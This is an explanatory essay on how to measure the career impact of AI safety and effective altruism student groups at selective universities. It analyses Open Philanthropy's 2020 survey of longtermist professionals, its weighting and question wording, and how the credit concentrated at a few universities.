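# The career impact of AI safety and effective altruism groups at selective universities

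## What university groups do and what it means to measure their impact

Effective altruism is a social movement and a field of research. Its followers look for the ways of helping others that do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and try to act on what they find. The movement took its name in 2011, and its members fund malaria nets, campaign against factory farming and plan for pandemics. Many of them hold to longtermism, which *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's online introduction, describes as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. That view leads some of them to work on AI safety, which uses technical research and policy to try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The central technical difficulty is the alignment problem of making sure that AI systems continue to further human values once they match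 or surpass human abilities. According to the introduction, a few thousand researchers work on alignment, while hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, work on making AI more powerful.

A field that small needs more people, and funders call the work of recruiting and training them "capacity building", as distinct from the field's research or policy work. Much capacity building happens in university groups, which are student-run clubs that introduce members to effective altruism or AI safety through reading groups, talks, retreats and projects.

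### Two kinds of student group

Effective altruism groups predate AI safety groups. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in Oxford in 2012, and it has long supported student organisers. CEA says the groups exist to find and develop talented people, keep them involved, and direct them towards the world's most pressing problems. A typical group runs an introductory "fellowship", an unpaid discussion course. Its organisers also talk one to one with the keenest members and help them find openings and get to conferences. In principle the groups favour no single cause, and CEA wrote in October 2024 that it wanted their graduates to go into AI safety, animal welfare and global development. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that began as part of CEA, advises people on how to do good with their careers.

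AI safety groups began inside these clubs. In January 2021 the researcher Richard Ngo put together a syllabus called AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most tasks). By the middle of 2022 at least nine university groups had run it in a single semester, including those at Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, Stanford and MIT. Organisers soon found two reasons to use a separate name. To most computer science students "effective altruism" sounds unrelated to computers, and a club about AI could also include people who cared about the problem but didn't share the philosophy. The Harvard AI Safety Team started in 2022, after students had spent a full semester handing out books on existential risk and holding weekly dinners. Its organisers then wrote individually to people they already knew were interested. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative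 (OAISI) split off later, becoming an independent organisation in the summer of 2024.

The organisations supporting the groups also split between effective altruism and AI safety. Covarrubias (2023) explained that CEA's groups team had begun to help AI safety clubs because no established organisation did, and planned to move that work out of CEA within six months. The planned mentoring programme ended up at Kairos, a nonprofit that began work in mid-2024. Both kinds of group were funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). A few months before the renaming, Open Philanthropy closed its own programme for university groups and passed most of the AI safety clubs to Kairos, having already passed the effective altruism clubs to CEA. Kairos now gives each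 club $500 to start with, then a budget that the organisers draft with an experienced mentor. Coefficient Giving still funds this work indirectly, through a two-year grant of $50 million to Kairos (Kairos, 2026).

The older kind of group still exists. In 2024 CEA chose ten universities for more intensive support (Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge). *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), a CEA report, says that CEA has since revived several of the groups there, including Stanford's. A student at one of these universities may well belong to both kinds of group, which is one reason records of "group membership" are hard to compare.

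### From a reading group to a job

A hypothetical student, Ruth, is in her second year of computer science at a selective university and first hears of the AI safety group through the mailing list of an advanced course. The *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes this kind of deliberate recruitment. Both groups advertised to advanced computer science and mathematics classes and used friendships to reach the most promising technical students.

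Ruth joins the introductory reading course. In the AGI Safety Fundamentals format, she spends about two and a half hours a week on readings and exercises, then an hour and a half discussing them with a facilitator and a few other students. The course covers topics from the basics of machine learning to methods for supervising AI systems, with some time on careers. She could have studied similar material without the group, because the nonprofit BlueDot Impact teaches AI safety courses online.

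Ruth next goes to a retreat or workshop. Kairos runs one series, the Global Challenges Project, in which about 30 people meet in person. It considers short workshops the best way it knows to move people who have already heard of AI safety into full-time work. Ruth then tries research, for which Kairos runs SPAR, a part-time remote programme that matches beginners with experienced researchers. SPAR's autumn 2025 round had 309 participants on 80 projects. Then she applies to MATS, a full-time fellowship that has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, according to MATS. For its autumn 2026 cohort, based in Berkeley and London, MATS offered ten weeks of work under a mentor from a company such as Anthropic or a nonprofit such as Redwood Research. It also offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing. After the fellowship, a safety team hires her.

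Only that last step, a move into full-time work in the field, is a career change in the strict sense. Internships, part-time projects and plans to work on AI safety are much more common and much easier to count. Open Philanthropy's surveys also cover longtermist work, a broader category than AI safety. Longtermist work aims to improve the long-run future, and in practice it is mostly work on AI risk, biosecurity and building the communities around them.

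Few students who join a group go on to a full-time post in the field. CEA's target for each group at its ten chosen universities is that 50 or more students a year finish the introductory course and eight or more newly committed people take significant action. Later stages are also selective. SPAR drew 6,000 applications for a recent round in which Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) reports that it is not uncommon for the strongest students to go from vague interest to a full-time post in six to twelve months. By the time Ruth has such a post, the club, the workshop, SPAR and MATS can each truthfully list her among their successes.

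### The claim and the place of selective universities in it

Chin and Rodskog call university groups "among the most reliable producers of AI safety talent" and want more of them, since by their count only 37 of the top 100 American universities have one. CEA's job advertisement *Strategy Lead* credits effective altruism groups with an "outstanding track record of accelerating the careers" of people in related work. Both texts are recruiting pitches, and they make different claims. A group produces talent when it brings in people who would otherwise have done something else, but it can accelerate a career just by bringing in sooner someone who was already on the way. That speed-up can be worth much less.

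Much of the case for university groups depends on where selective universities' students are in their lives. CEA made this argument in an earlier appeal for full-time organisers, part of a programme it later discontinued. It reasoned that the world's top universities bring together hundreds of thousands of talented, ambitious and altruistic people at an age when they are thinking about their values and, for the last time, have many careers open to them. It quoted Claire Zabel, who had made tens of millions of dollars in movement-building grants, as saying that she knew of no other place with such a density of gifted people at an age when they take on new plans. If that is right, an hour of organising achieves more at Stanford than at most other places.

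One reader of the appeal disputed its premise, noting that about a third of Nobel prizes had gone to people who took their first degree outside the world's top 100 universities, and that the honours college at Penn State has entrance scores similar to Princeton's. Another replied that the concentration of talented students matters more to an organiser than their total number outside elite universities. Concentration does make these students easier to find, but it also makes the groups' effect harder to measure, because many graduates of Harvard and Cambridge go on to competitive jobs of every sort with or without a club. CEA defines a "top university" as one that consistently graduates a high concentration of future leaders, thinkers and philanthropists, so some of the success of a group's alumni reflects the choice of university rather than the group's work.

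### Exposure, attributed impact and counterfactual impact

A group's "impact" can mean three things. Exposure is having taken part in the group, regardless of its effect. Attributed impact is the influence on a person's career that they credit to the group. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group.

Suppose that Ruth works in AI safety for 40 years. She took the group's reading course and went on its retreat, so a count by exposure credits the group with all 40 years. In a survey about what brought her into the field, she gives the group 30 per cent of the credit, MATS half, and a book the rest, so a count by attribution credits the group with 12 years. Now suppose that without a group on campus she would have found BlueDot's online course the following year and reached the same job a year later. The group's counterfactual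 impact is then one year of work. This is purely a speed-up, though anyone who thinks the next few years will be decisive for AI would value that year more than the average of the other 39.

Attribution can also understate a group's impact. Suppose instead that Ruth was heading for a bank until an organiser talked to her over dinner, but years later she remembers only her mentor at MATS and gives MATS all the credit. Her attribution to the group is now zero, although its counterfactual impact is the full 40 years. If she also needed MATS to get hired, the counterfactual impact of MATS is 40 years as well. The survey requires shares of credit to add up to 100 per cent, but counterfactual impacts can overlap, so a funder who adds up those of every programme on Ruth's path will count 80 years of work from a person who does 40. A group's effect can also extend beyond the people exposed to it,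 since a member may pass a book or a job advertisement to a friend who never comes to a meeting. Covarrubias suspected in 2023 that existing cost-effectiveness models of AI safety programmes did not adequately capture such spillovers.

If *Y*₁ is the time a person spends in the field given the group and *Y*₀ is the time without it, the group's counterfactual impact on that person is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀. Only one of the two can be observed. Comparing members with other students gives a misleading estimate if they already differed before the members joined. For example, if 10 of every 100 members and 1 of every 100 non-members enter AI safety, the gap is 9 percentage points. If 6 of those 10 members would have entered anyway, the group caused only 4 of the entries, and the other 5 points come from differences between the people who joined and those who didn't. That part of the gap could be large for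 the Harvard team's first members, because its organisers admitted people who were already considering a career in alignment.

CEA's appeal for organisers cited the many former group leaders now working across the movement as evidence that running a group builds a career. A commenter objected that enthusiasm and hard work lead people both to run groups and to get good jobs, and said that running a group had hardly contributed to their own career. CEA accepted the point. In the same appeal, CEA put the output of the best campuses at eight to ten people a year before adjusting for what would have happened without the groups, and expected that adjustment to cut the impact "several-fold".

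Some organisations try to estimate their counterfactual impact directly. EffiSciences, which runs hackathons, talks and courses for students, scores its programmes in "counterfactual full-time equivalents", its own estimate of how much AI safety work people will do in the coming months because of the programme. Kairos checks whether the people it counts had contact with any other AI safety programme, and surveys participants before and after. These checks help, but a student who had contact only with Kairos might have found another programme without it, and Kairos acknowledges that this part of its estimate is harder to be sure of.

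There are several kinds of evidence on the groups. Open Philanthropy surveyed people in or near longtermist work in 2020 and 2023 and asked what had influenced them, which gives a measure of attributed impact. Wider surveys of the movement, published career histories and the groups' own alumni lists mostly record exposure. A few studies compare participants with similar people who did not take part, which comes closest to observing the missing *Y*₀. Cost-effectiveness models use explicit assumptions in place of the missing *Y*₀. The most detailed of these models are from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and field-building.

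## The 2020 survey of longtermist professionals

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people what had led them towards longtermist work and what had helped them do more good. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* says the funder hoped to make better grants by learning which community-building efforts had mattered to such people. Rose ran the survey with the grantmaker Claire Zabel and published the results in August and September 2021. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a colleague, adds that the team also wanted this survey, and a similar one in 2023, to help it evaluate past grants, so the surveyors were partly assessing their own spending.

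The results are mostly about effective altruism groups. The survey closed about two months before Richard Ngo compiled the syllabus that the early AI safety clubs used, and respondents mentioned only a few topic-specific groups, such as an AI safety reading group. But many respondents worked on AI risk or planned to, so the survey still bears on whether effective altruism groups supplied people to AI safety.

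### Who took part

Open Philanthropy chose whom to survey and did not accept volunteers. It asked well-connected people in technical AI safety, biosecurity, community-building and several other fields to recommend candidates, and Zabel then adjusted the list with advice from colleagues. Typical candidates did longtermist work or were interested in it, and their careers seemed likely to do a great deal of good. Since mid-2017, the advisers had either first noticed them or come to think much more highly of them. They also knew the movement, or someone in it, well enough not to find a long personal questionnaire strange.

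The surveyors gave advisers a rough standard for including someone: the adviser should be willing to spend at least a few hours a year helping the person, and to give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than lose the person from the field permanently. The surveyors expected advisers to interpret this standard differently and acknowledged a lot of noise in the selection. Some advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about, which could have biased the sample towards people those organisations had helped.

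Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take the survey and 217 responded, a rate of about 90 per cent. Respondents could take $200 as payment or have it donated to a charity. The surveyors had told people to expect the form to take two hours but later estimated that it took closer to three, and its length was the most common complaint. The 2020 EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran for the wider movement, took about 20 minutes and reached roughly ten times as many people. Non-response can't have distorted Open Philanthropy's results much because so few people declined, but the choice of whom to invite could have distorted them far more.

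*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose 2021) reports that 39 per cent of respondents held a doctorate or were working towards one, 68 per cent had studied a scientific or technical subject, and 61 per cent had studied at one of 15 top-ranked universities. They reported much more engagement with effective altruism than respondents to the EA Survey did, as one would expect from how the advisers chose them. They were fairly young, and many had not settled on a field. Rose sorted them by the work they seemed likely to aim for and placed many in an "unsure/unclear" category, which included some people who might never do longtermist work. Respondents ranged from professionals with years in the field to promising people whom an adviser had noticed, so the 217 respondents can't be counted as 217 career changes in the strict sense.

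The preference for recent arrivals only partly worked. Zabel and Rose wanted to learn about programmes as they had been since mid-2017, but the median respondent had first heard of effective altruism or a related set of ideas in 2015. It then seems to have taken people two to four years to become prominent enough for an adviser to recommend them. The sample therefore largely missed anyone who had been prominent before 2017 or was too new for the advisers to know. Rose had no clean data on dates but thought that most of the influences in the answers fell between 2015 and 2018, so the results are best read as a history of the groups that students joined in those years.

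### Secret weights

The surveyors thought that even within this selected pool, some careers would do far more good than others. They wanted to see whether particular programmes had mainly helped the people whose careers they expected to do the most good, so they gave each person a respondent weight for the expected altruistic value of their career from a longtermist point of view. Two people with a weight of 50 count for as much as one person with a weight of 100.

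To set the weights, the surveyors wrote a short summary of each respondent's background and plans and collected comments from advisers who knew them. One adviser then gave each of the 217 respondents a number, relying mostly on general expectations because they didn't know most of the people. Other advisers entered their own numbers where they disagreed. After some discussion, the surveyors put the numbers on a common scale and averaged them. Most weights were below 100, and a few were much larger. Six respondents who worked at Open Philanthropy or were close to it all got the same weight, to avoid the awkwardness of ranking them. Only the survey team and the advisers involved have had access to the numbers.

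The surveyors stressed that the weights are guesses. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights, because they had had time to do impressive things, while the advisers assumed that newcomers would turn out closer to average. Weighted results therefore favour whatever influenced the earlier arrivals. They also reflect the funder's views about which problems matter most. As a check, the surveyors dropped everyone with a weight of 25 or less, about 30 per cent of the sample, and found that the main results hardly changed. This removed the people the advisers knew least about, but it didn't test the effect of the few very large weights, which can change a weighted total the most.

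### Four measures of credit

The surveyors asked about influences in several ways and used the answers to compute four measures of how much each influence had helped. Two of the measures came from open questions near the start of the form. The surveyors asked what had raised respondents' expected positive impact on the world above the "default outcome" for people with similar abilities and a similar start in life, such as siblings or classmates. Respondents wrote freely about their teenage years, the years since they turned 19, the people who had mattered to them and anything else that came to mind. The instructions told them to consider a wide range of influences, including those from outside effective altruism.

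Respondents then picked, from everything they had written, the four factors that had mattered most. This gave 867 listings, almost exactly four per person, although about 20 early testers could list five and some people listed fewer. The **top factors** measure is an item's share of these listings. Answers included single conversations and "my mom". Open Philanthropy's staff grouped the listings by hand, counting both "Finding 80K online" and "80k Coaching" under 80,000 Hours, and split any listing that named two things. Only about 38 per cent of the listings named a specific person or one of the organisations, writings and meeting places that the surveyors tracked. About another 11 per cent were clearly connected with effective altruism but too general to assign, such as "EA community".

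The **free-text mentions** measure uses the same answers to calculate the percentage of respondents who mentioned an item anywhere in this part of the form, whether or not it made their final four. It has many more data points than the top factors measure, but it counts an item the same whether it influenced the respondent a lot or a little.

A later table in the form listed 34 influences chosen in advance. These were organisations, works such as books and blogs, and "discussion platforms", meaning online forums and groups that meet in person. Student groups shared a row with city groups, labelled "Local EA groups, including student groups". Respondents rated how each influence had affected them on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" through neutral to "helped me a lot". They could use each extreme answer at most three times.

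A rating of "slightly helped" is worth 1 **impact point**, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10. The three grades of hindrance are worth −1, −3 and −10. If a respondent ticked more than one answer for the same influence, the surveyors took the average. An influence's weighted score is the sum of *w* × *v* over all respondents, where *v* is a respondent's rating in points and *w* is their weight. Its share is that score divided by the total for all influences. In the unweighted version, every *w* is 1.

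Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical student, is one of three respondents, and the table lists only a university group and an employer. Ruth learned a lot from the group but lost a term's study to running its events, so she ticks both "slightly hindered" and "helped". Her rating is (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point. A second respondent says the group helped a lot (10 points) and a third says it helped (3 points), so the group gets 14 points in total. Only the third respondent has dealt with the employer, and says it helped a lot, so the employer gets 10 points. Without weights, the group gets 14 of the 24 points, or 58 per cent.

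Now suppose that Ruth and the second respondent each have a weight of 20 and the third has a weight of 100. The group's score becomes 20 + 200 + 300 = 520 and the employer's becomes 1,000, so the group's share drops to 34 per cent even though the answers are the same. Weighting similarly favoured OpenAI, whose employees tended to have high weights and to rate their employer highly. It did very well on the weighted measures and substantially worse on the unweighted ones.

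The choice of 1, 3 and 10 points also matters because it counts one large influence as much as ten slight ones. A flatter scale would have favoured whatever helped many people a little. Because respondents could give only three "helped a lot" answers, a fourth influence could receive no more than 3 points, however much it had helped.

For the last measure, **top influences**, respondents named up to three items from the table that had helped them most. They could also write in other influences, but these made up only 6 per cent of answers.

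### What groups received

Of the 217 respondents, 155 (71 per cent) had had some contact with a local group. This figure measures only exposure. The amount of credit respondents gave the groups depended on how the surveyors asked.

| Measure | How respondents answered | What it counts | Weighted rank of local groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top factors | In their own words | The four largest influences | First, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours |
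| Free-text mentions | In their own words | Influences of any size | First, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours |
| Impact points | By rating 34 listed items | Help of any size, less hindrance | Fourth or seventh |
| Top influences | By choosing from the same list | The three largest influences | Fourth or seventh |

Groups were therefore among the few influences that scored well under every counting method the surveyors used. The others were 80,000 Hours, CEA, the Future of Humanity Institute (a now-closed research centre at Oxford) and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. Rose reports in the groups section of *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021) that respondents named groups far more often than any of the other 33 items on the top factors question.

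The respondents spread their credit so thinly that even the highest-scoring item got no more than 10 per cent of the impact points. It got only about 40 times as many points as the lowest-scoring item, whereas before the survey Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts would prove over 100 times as important as the rest. Rose found that, depending on the measure, organisations together got 60 to 70 per cent of the credit, books and other writings 20 to 30 per cent, and groups and discussion platforms 10 to 20 per cent. The last category includes online forums, so the groups' own share was smaller.

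Individual people received much of the credit when the surveyors included them. On the top factors measure, about 40 per cent of the credit went to organisations, 30 per cent to specific people the respondent had dealt with directly, 15 per cent to writings and 10 per cent to groups and discussion platforms. Those percentages cover only the 38 per cent of listings that the surveyors could assign. Groups and platforms made up about 4 per cent of all 867 listings, or roughly 30 to 40. So although 71 per cent of respondents had been in contact with a group, probably fewer than one in five listed a group among the four things that had mattered most to them. Groups still ranked first, since each of the items ranked third to fifth in the unweighted count, including CEA, was named by fewer than 16 people.

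Groups, people and organisations are also harder to separate than the percentages suggest, because respondents can credit a later influence for what a group began. Most of CEA's impact points came from its conferences, EA Global and the smaller EAGx events, which some members reach through their group. Respondents could credit both the group and the conference in the table of 34, but they could name only four top factors and may well have left out the group.

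Rose went back through the answers to identify which groups each person had attended. There were 66 groups, including city groups such as EA London. In 10 of the 155 cases, Rose couldn't identify the group with confidence. In another 8, Open Philanthropy changed the respondent's rating because it didn't fit the rest of their account, for instance lowering "helped" to "slightly helped" where the group seemed to have played no key part.

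University groups received 64 per cent of the impact points given to all groups before weighting and 76 per cent after it. About half of all groups' points went to groups at four universities. The weighted share is higher because respondents whose careers the funder valued more tended to give university groups more of the credit. This does not prove that university groups were better at helping people, because so many respondents had attended a university with an active group.

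These percentages are shares of the credit that went to groups. Local groups received at most 10 per cent of all impact points in the table, and university groups accounted for at most about three-quarters of that, so university groups received no more than about 8 per cent of all points. An equal division among the 34 items would have given each 3 per cent.

A fair number of the people who credited a group had founded it or helped to run it, and some said the group had affected them through that role. Organisers have to read more, speak in public and deal with people in the field, so organising plausibly has a larger effect than attending. But the objection to CEA's appeal applies here too, since keen people are more likely to start clubs. Rose does not separate organisers' points from those of ordinary members, so the results can't show how much an ordinary member got out of a reading group.

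### Why the wording changed the ranking

Survey researchers have long known that people answer differently when they are given a list of options. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll that asked voters, after the 2008 American presidential election, which one issue had mattered most to them. When the interviewer read out five issues, 58 per cent chose the economy and 8 per cent gave an answer that was not on the list. When voters had to answer in their own words, 35 per cent named the economy and 43 per cent gave an answer that was not among the five.

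Listing an item prompts people to credit it, but this helps some items more than others. Someone who would have named their university group anyway doesn't need the prompt, whereas an organisation that worked in the background may come to mind only when people see its name. The most extreme case was the funder, Open Philanthropy, which ranked first or second on the measures that used the list but 13th or 15th when people answered in their own words. Its staff advised readers to ignore the high ranking because they had run the survey themselves and couldn't tell whether people were crediting Open Philanthropy for other listed items it had funded. Because the rankings are relative, items that gained more from the list pushed others down, including groups.

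The surveyors had no firm explanation for the pattern, but they suggested two ways a list might affect answers. People asked whether an organisation helped them may unknowingly answer the easier question of whether they like it, which would make the answers worse. A list could also improve answers by reminding people of something important they had forgotten, though only for the items on the list.

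The surveyors compared the answers of 50 respondents in detail. About 20 per cent had named an organisation, work or group among their four top factors, but left it out when choosing their three top influences from a table of 34 items, and chose something that had not been among the four instead. Taken literally, these answers conflict. If a student's group was one of her four top factors and a certain book was not, the book can't have influenced her more than the group. Some of these respondents may have remembered the book only when they saw its title in the table. Others were probably tired or unsure, since they were, in the surveyors' words, "humans filling out very long web forms".

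The open questions were also subject to bias. All the respondents knew that the funder was interested in effective altruism, so they already had the movement in mind when they answered. It helped that the free-text part came before the table, because people are much more likely to repeat items from a list once they have seen it. Pew Research Center generally puts its open questions early for the same reason.

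The surveyors recommended giving the four imperfect measures about equal weight, but the measures are not independent. Top factors and free-text mentions both come from the same written answers, and the other two both depend on the same table, so the advice amounts to weighting answers given with a list and answers given without one about equally. The top factors question is the better measure of whether groups made a large difference to people's lives. Respondents had to compare groups with everything else that had happened to them, including family and character, and nobody suggested the answer. Its weakness is that each item had few listings, though the groups' lead in the raw count was wide enough that a few listings either way would not have removed it.

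### Success stories known to the funder

The survey recorded how people who were doing longtermist work, or seemed likely to, had come to it. Rose called it primarily data about success stories. It captured very little about students who started towards longtermist work but gave it up, or about those who never started but might have in different circumstances. The respondents were probably a small fraction of everyone who had belonged to the 66 groups. A group that inspired five respondents might have had 50 members or 500, so the figure of 155 contacts can't be turned into a success rate.

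The same gap affects the evidence of harm. Negative ratings made up less than 10 per cent of the points for all but a few of the 34 influences, although the surveyors had tried to draw out criticism by asking for even weak or intuitive complaints. But anyone a group had put off completely was unlikely to be on a list of promising longtermists. People who had been partly put off could still be on it, so the survey provides some evidence about harm, though less than about help.

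People also had to be known to Open Philanthropy or its advisers to be invited, and the surveyors expected to have missed many others doing equally valuable work. Joining a well-connected group is one way a young person becomes known to such advisers. Someone who came to AI safety through a computer science department, with no ties to the movement, was less likely to be invited and could not have credited a group. A sample of the whole field might therefore have given groups a smaller share of the credit.

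Open Philanthropy could see who gave each answer, although respondents could also tell it something anonymously through a separate form. Many respondents worked in a small field where Open Philanthropy was a major source of money, and they knew it would use the results in deciding on grants. Those who wanted their former student group to be funded had a reason to rate it generously, and those who expected to apply for grants had a reason to avoid criticizing anyone. It is unknown how much this affected the answers. Comparisons between influences would be less affected if respondents were equally generous to all of them.

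Even candid answers measure attributed impact, not counterfactual impact. In the free-text part, the surveyors told people not to worry about counterfactuals yet, because a later question would ask whether some other event would have had a similar effect. None of the four measures uses the answers to that later question, so a group that brought someone in and a group that sped them up by a year could receive the same 10 points.

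Rose ran no significance tests, judging that simple averages and charts suited a sample of at most 217. A reader replied that this was too modest because each person had rated many items, and a few thousand ratings allow firmer comparisons between influences than the number of people suggests. The reader also thought the survey had reached a very large share of its small target population. More statistical power would help show whether groups really outscored, say, a particular book in this sample, but the survey would still leave out people the advisers didn't know.

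Outsiders can't settle such questions because Open Philanthropy published only part of the data. It gave the ten highest scores on each measure, with most percentages rounded to the nearest 0.2 of a point. It withheld the rest because it considered the evidence too weak to justify harming low-scoring organisations. It also removed the names of some groups to protect respondents. It offered to discuss sharing a fuller version with people who could use it in their work.

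## How much of the credit went to a few selective universities

About half the credit that respondents to the 2020 survey gave to groups went to those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard. Rose compared the impact points of all 66 groups.

| Set of groups | Share of all groups' points, unweighted | Share, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| The ten highest-scoring groups of any kind | 63% | 73% |
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
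| Groups at top-15 universities | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

The share of points per university drops steeply after the first four. Without weights, groups at those four got 44 per cent of the points, or an average of 11 per cent per university. Groups at the other 11 universities in the top 15, including MIT and Princeton, got 12 per cent in total, or about 1 per cent per university, calculated by subtracting one overlapping row from another. Groups at universities outside the top 15 got 8 per cent, and city and topic groups got the remaining 36 per cent.

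Open Philanthropy defined the top 15 by averaging two international rankings, the QS list for 2019 and the Times Higher Education list for 2020. Neither ranks colleges that teach only undergraduates, so the top 15 leaves out America's liberal arts colleges. It also leaves out the University of California, Berkeley, which Rose thought was the only debatable case that would change the results much. Including Berkeley would raise the top-15 groups' weighted share from 61 to 65 per cent. Those 4 percentage points are half of the 8 per cent that the 11 lower-scoring universities in the top 15 received together after weighting. Groups at universities outside the top 15 received more than those 11, with 15 per cent of the weighted points, or 11 per cent without Berkeley. A few respondents with very large weights could account for this, but rank alone is still a poor guide to which groups got credit.

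Rose did not publish a similar breakdown for the top factors measure, because there was too little data on each group.

### The four universities' share of all credit

Half of the credit for groups is a much smaller part of the credit for everything. By Rose's count, groups and discussion platforms together received 10 to 20 per cent of it. Taking the highest figure for each step gives

0.20 × 0.53 = 0.106,

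so groups at the four universities received at most about a tenth of the total. With the lowest figures the answer is 0.10 × 0.44, or about 4 per cent.

A tenth is an upper bound because the calculation counts all the credit for groups and platforms as credit for groups, when some of it went to online forums, Facebook and meet-ups for readers of rationalist blogs, none of which are among the 66 groups. The limit is lower for impact points, the measure on which the 53 per cent is based. All local groups together received at most 10 per cent of those points, so the four universities' groups received at most about 5 per cent (0.10 × 0.53).

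### Why older and larger groups would lead anyway

A group's total depends on how many students it could reach, for how long, and how much it helped each of them. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard were much older than some groups at other top universities, which began in 2016 or later. Most of the influences in the survey date from 2015 to 2018, so a group that started in 2017 missed half that period. Rose warned that these differences in age confound any use of the scores as a forecast.

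A group can score five times as high as an equally good one only because it is older and its university is larger. Oxford had about 12,000 undergraduates in 2019 and MIT about 4,500. If their groups were equally good, meaning that they earned the same number of points per student per year, but Oxford's ran for all four years and MIT's for only the last two, Oxford's would score (12,000 × 4) ÷ (4,500 × 2), or more than five times as many points as MIT's. The two-year figure for MIT is invented for this example.

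One would need to know group membership, and university enrollment is only a rough proxy for it. Open Philanthropy did not adjust its lists of the most helpful influences for size or cost.

Harvard's total also covers four separate groups that respondents mentioned, each with its own leaders and events. Only one was the undergraduate club. The share for "four universities" therefore combines at least seven groups. More groups also means more organisers, who may well gain more than ordinary members do.

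The way the funder found its respondents could have added to the lead. Oxford was home to both CEA and the Future of Humanity Institute, so a member of the Oxford group was more likely to meet someone the funder might consult than an equally able student in a new group elsewhere. Rose noticed that the few people who declined the survey seemed more likely to be on the fringes of the funder's social network. People at or beyond those fringes were also the ones advisers were most likely to overlook in the first place.

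The groups' age probably also explains part of the rise from 44 to 53 per cent after weighting, because the weights favoured people who had been in the field longer, and older groups had more time to produce such people. The unweighted figure avoids this problem but not the others.

A university's score may also depend on who ran its group. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says university groups can drastically increase the number of students entering the field, but are liable to fall apart without strong organisers. A high score for Oxford may thus reflect the work of a handful of people who ran its group around 2016. Student organisers graduate every few years, so a funder who supports the Oxford group today is supporting different people.

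### Where the respondents had studied

Most respondents had also studied at a selective university themselves. Sixty-one per cent had attended a top-15 university, including those who went there only as postgraduates, and 44 per cent had attended one as undergraduates. (These are shares of people, and the same two numbers appear in the table of group points by coincidence.) Adding Berkeley to the list would raise the 61 per cent to 66.

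The undergraduate figure is the better guide to where people started. Open Philanthropy pointed out that Oxford was probably popular for postgraduate study partly because it had the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, a centre for research in philosophy and economics. Some respondents may have moved to Oxford because they already wanted to do longtermist work, and joined the local group afterwards. They would appear in the data as Oxford students who credited an Oxford group, even though they had chosen their field before they arrived.

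These universities were much less prominent in the wider movement. Open Philanthropy calculated that only about 15 per cent of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey had been undergraduates at one of the same 15 universities. Rethink Charity, which ran the survey, received 1,556 usable answers about undergraduate study, and 7.7 per cent of them named Oxford or Cambridge. Those two universities accounted for about 16 per cent of Open Philanthropy's sample, roughly twice their share of the survey. The other 13 accounted for around 28 per cent of Open Philanthropy's sample, about four times their survey share of around 7 per cent.

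The people the funder considered most promising were about three times as likely as other followers of effective altruism to have been undergraduates at a top-15 university. Better groups at those universities could have contributed by steering more members towards longtermist careers. But the funder and its advisers also chose people whose careers they expected to be unusually valuable, and the qualities they looked for are probably similar to those that get a person into MIT. Rose attributed the differences between the two surveys to the funder's selectivity, the people it happened to know and its focus on longtermists, but wasn't sure how these had produced the pattern.

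Selection for ability could explain more of this concentration if able students cluster at a few universities. *Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools* argues that they are spread widely, based largely on evidence from one American high school, where any given top university rejected many, and probably most, of the applicants with the best test scores. The essay concludes that the top quarter of students at dozens of universities look much alike. If that is right, it is surprising that 15 universities supplied 44 per cent of the funder's sample, and active groups or a narrow network become more plausible explanations.

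Readers of the essay replied that top universities account for a larger share of people who meet a higher standard. One reader knew roughly 40 people who had attended training camps for academic Olympiads or reached the finals of research contests, and all but one or two had gone to top-10 universities. Two others looked up where very successful people had taken their first degrees. Of 32 recent winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, nine (28 per cent) had attended either a top-10 American university (six) or Oxford or Cambridge (three). Among founders of companies worth over $10 billion, the concentration was higher for younger people, and half of those under 35 who had studied in the United States had attended MIT or Stanford. Since nobody credits effective altruism groups with the careers of Turing Award winners, a large share of graduates from a few universities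 is normal in highly selected samples, and the 44 per cent is not in itself evidence that the groups had an effect.

### The case of MIT and Yale

Comparing universities within the survey is more informative. About 15 respondents (7 per cent) had been undergraduates at MIT, and about 17 (8 per cent) at each of Oxford and Cambridge, although MIT is much smaller. MIT had about 3.4 respondents for every thousand undergraduates enrolled in 2019, while Oxford and Cambridge had about 1.4. Open Philanthropy described MIT's rate as roughly twice theirs. It found that Yale's rate was similar to MIT's, and that Harvard's and Stanford's were similar to those of Oxford and Cambridge.

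The four universities whose groups received most of the credit therefore had the lower rates per head. If Harvard and Stanford each had about 7,000 undergraduates, roughly a quarter of the respondents had been undergraduates at these four universities, whose groups received 44 per cent of the unweighted credit. About 19 per cent of the respondents had been undergraduates at the other 11 universities on the list, whose groups received 12 per cent of the credit.

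The counts are small, with 15 people from MIT and about 35 from Oxford and Cambridge together, so allowing for chance, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from a little over 1 to about 4. Comparing by enrolment also probably understates the gap, because many English degrees take three years rather than the American four, so Oxford and Cambridge produce more graduates per enrolled student.

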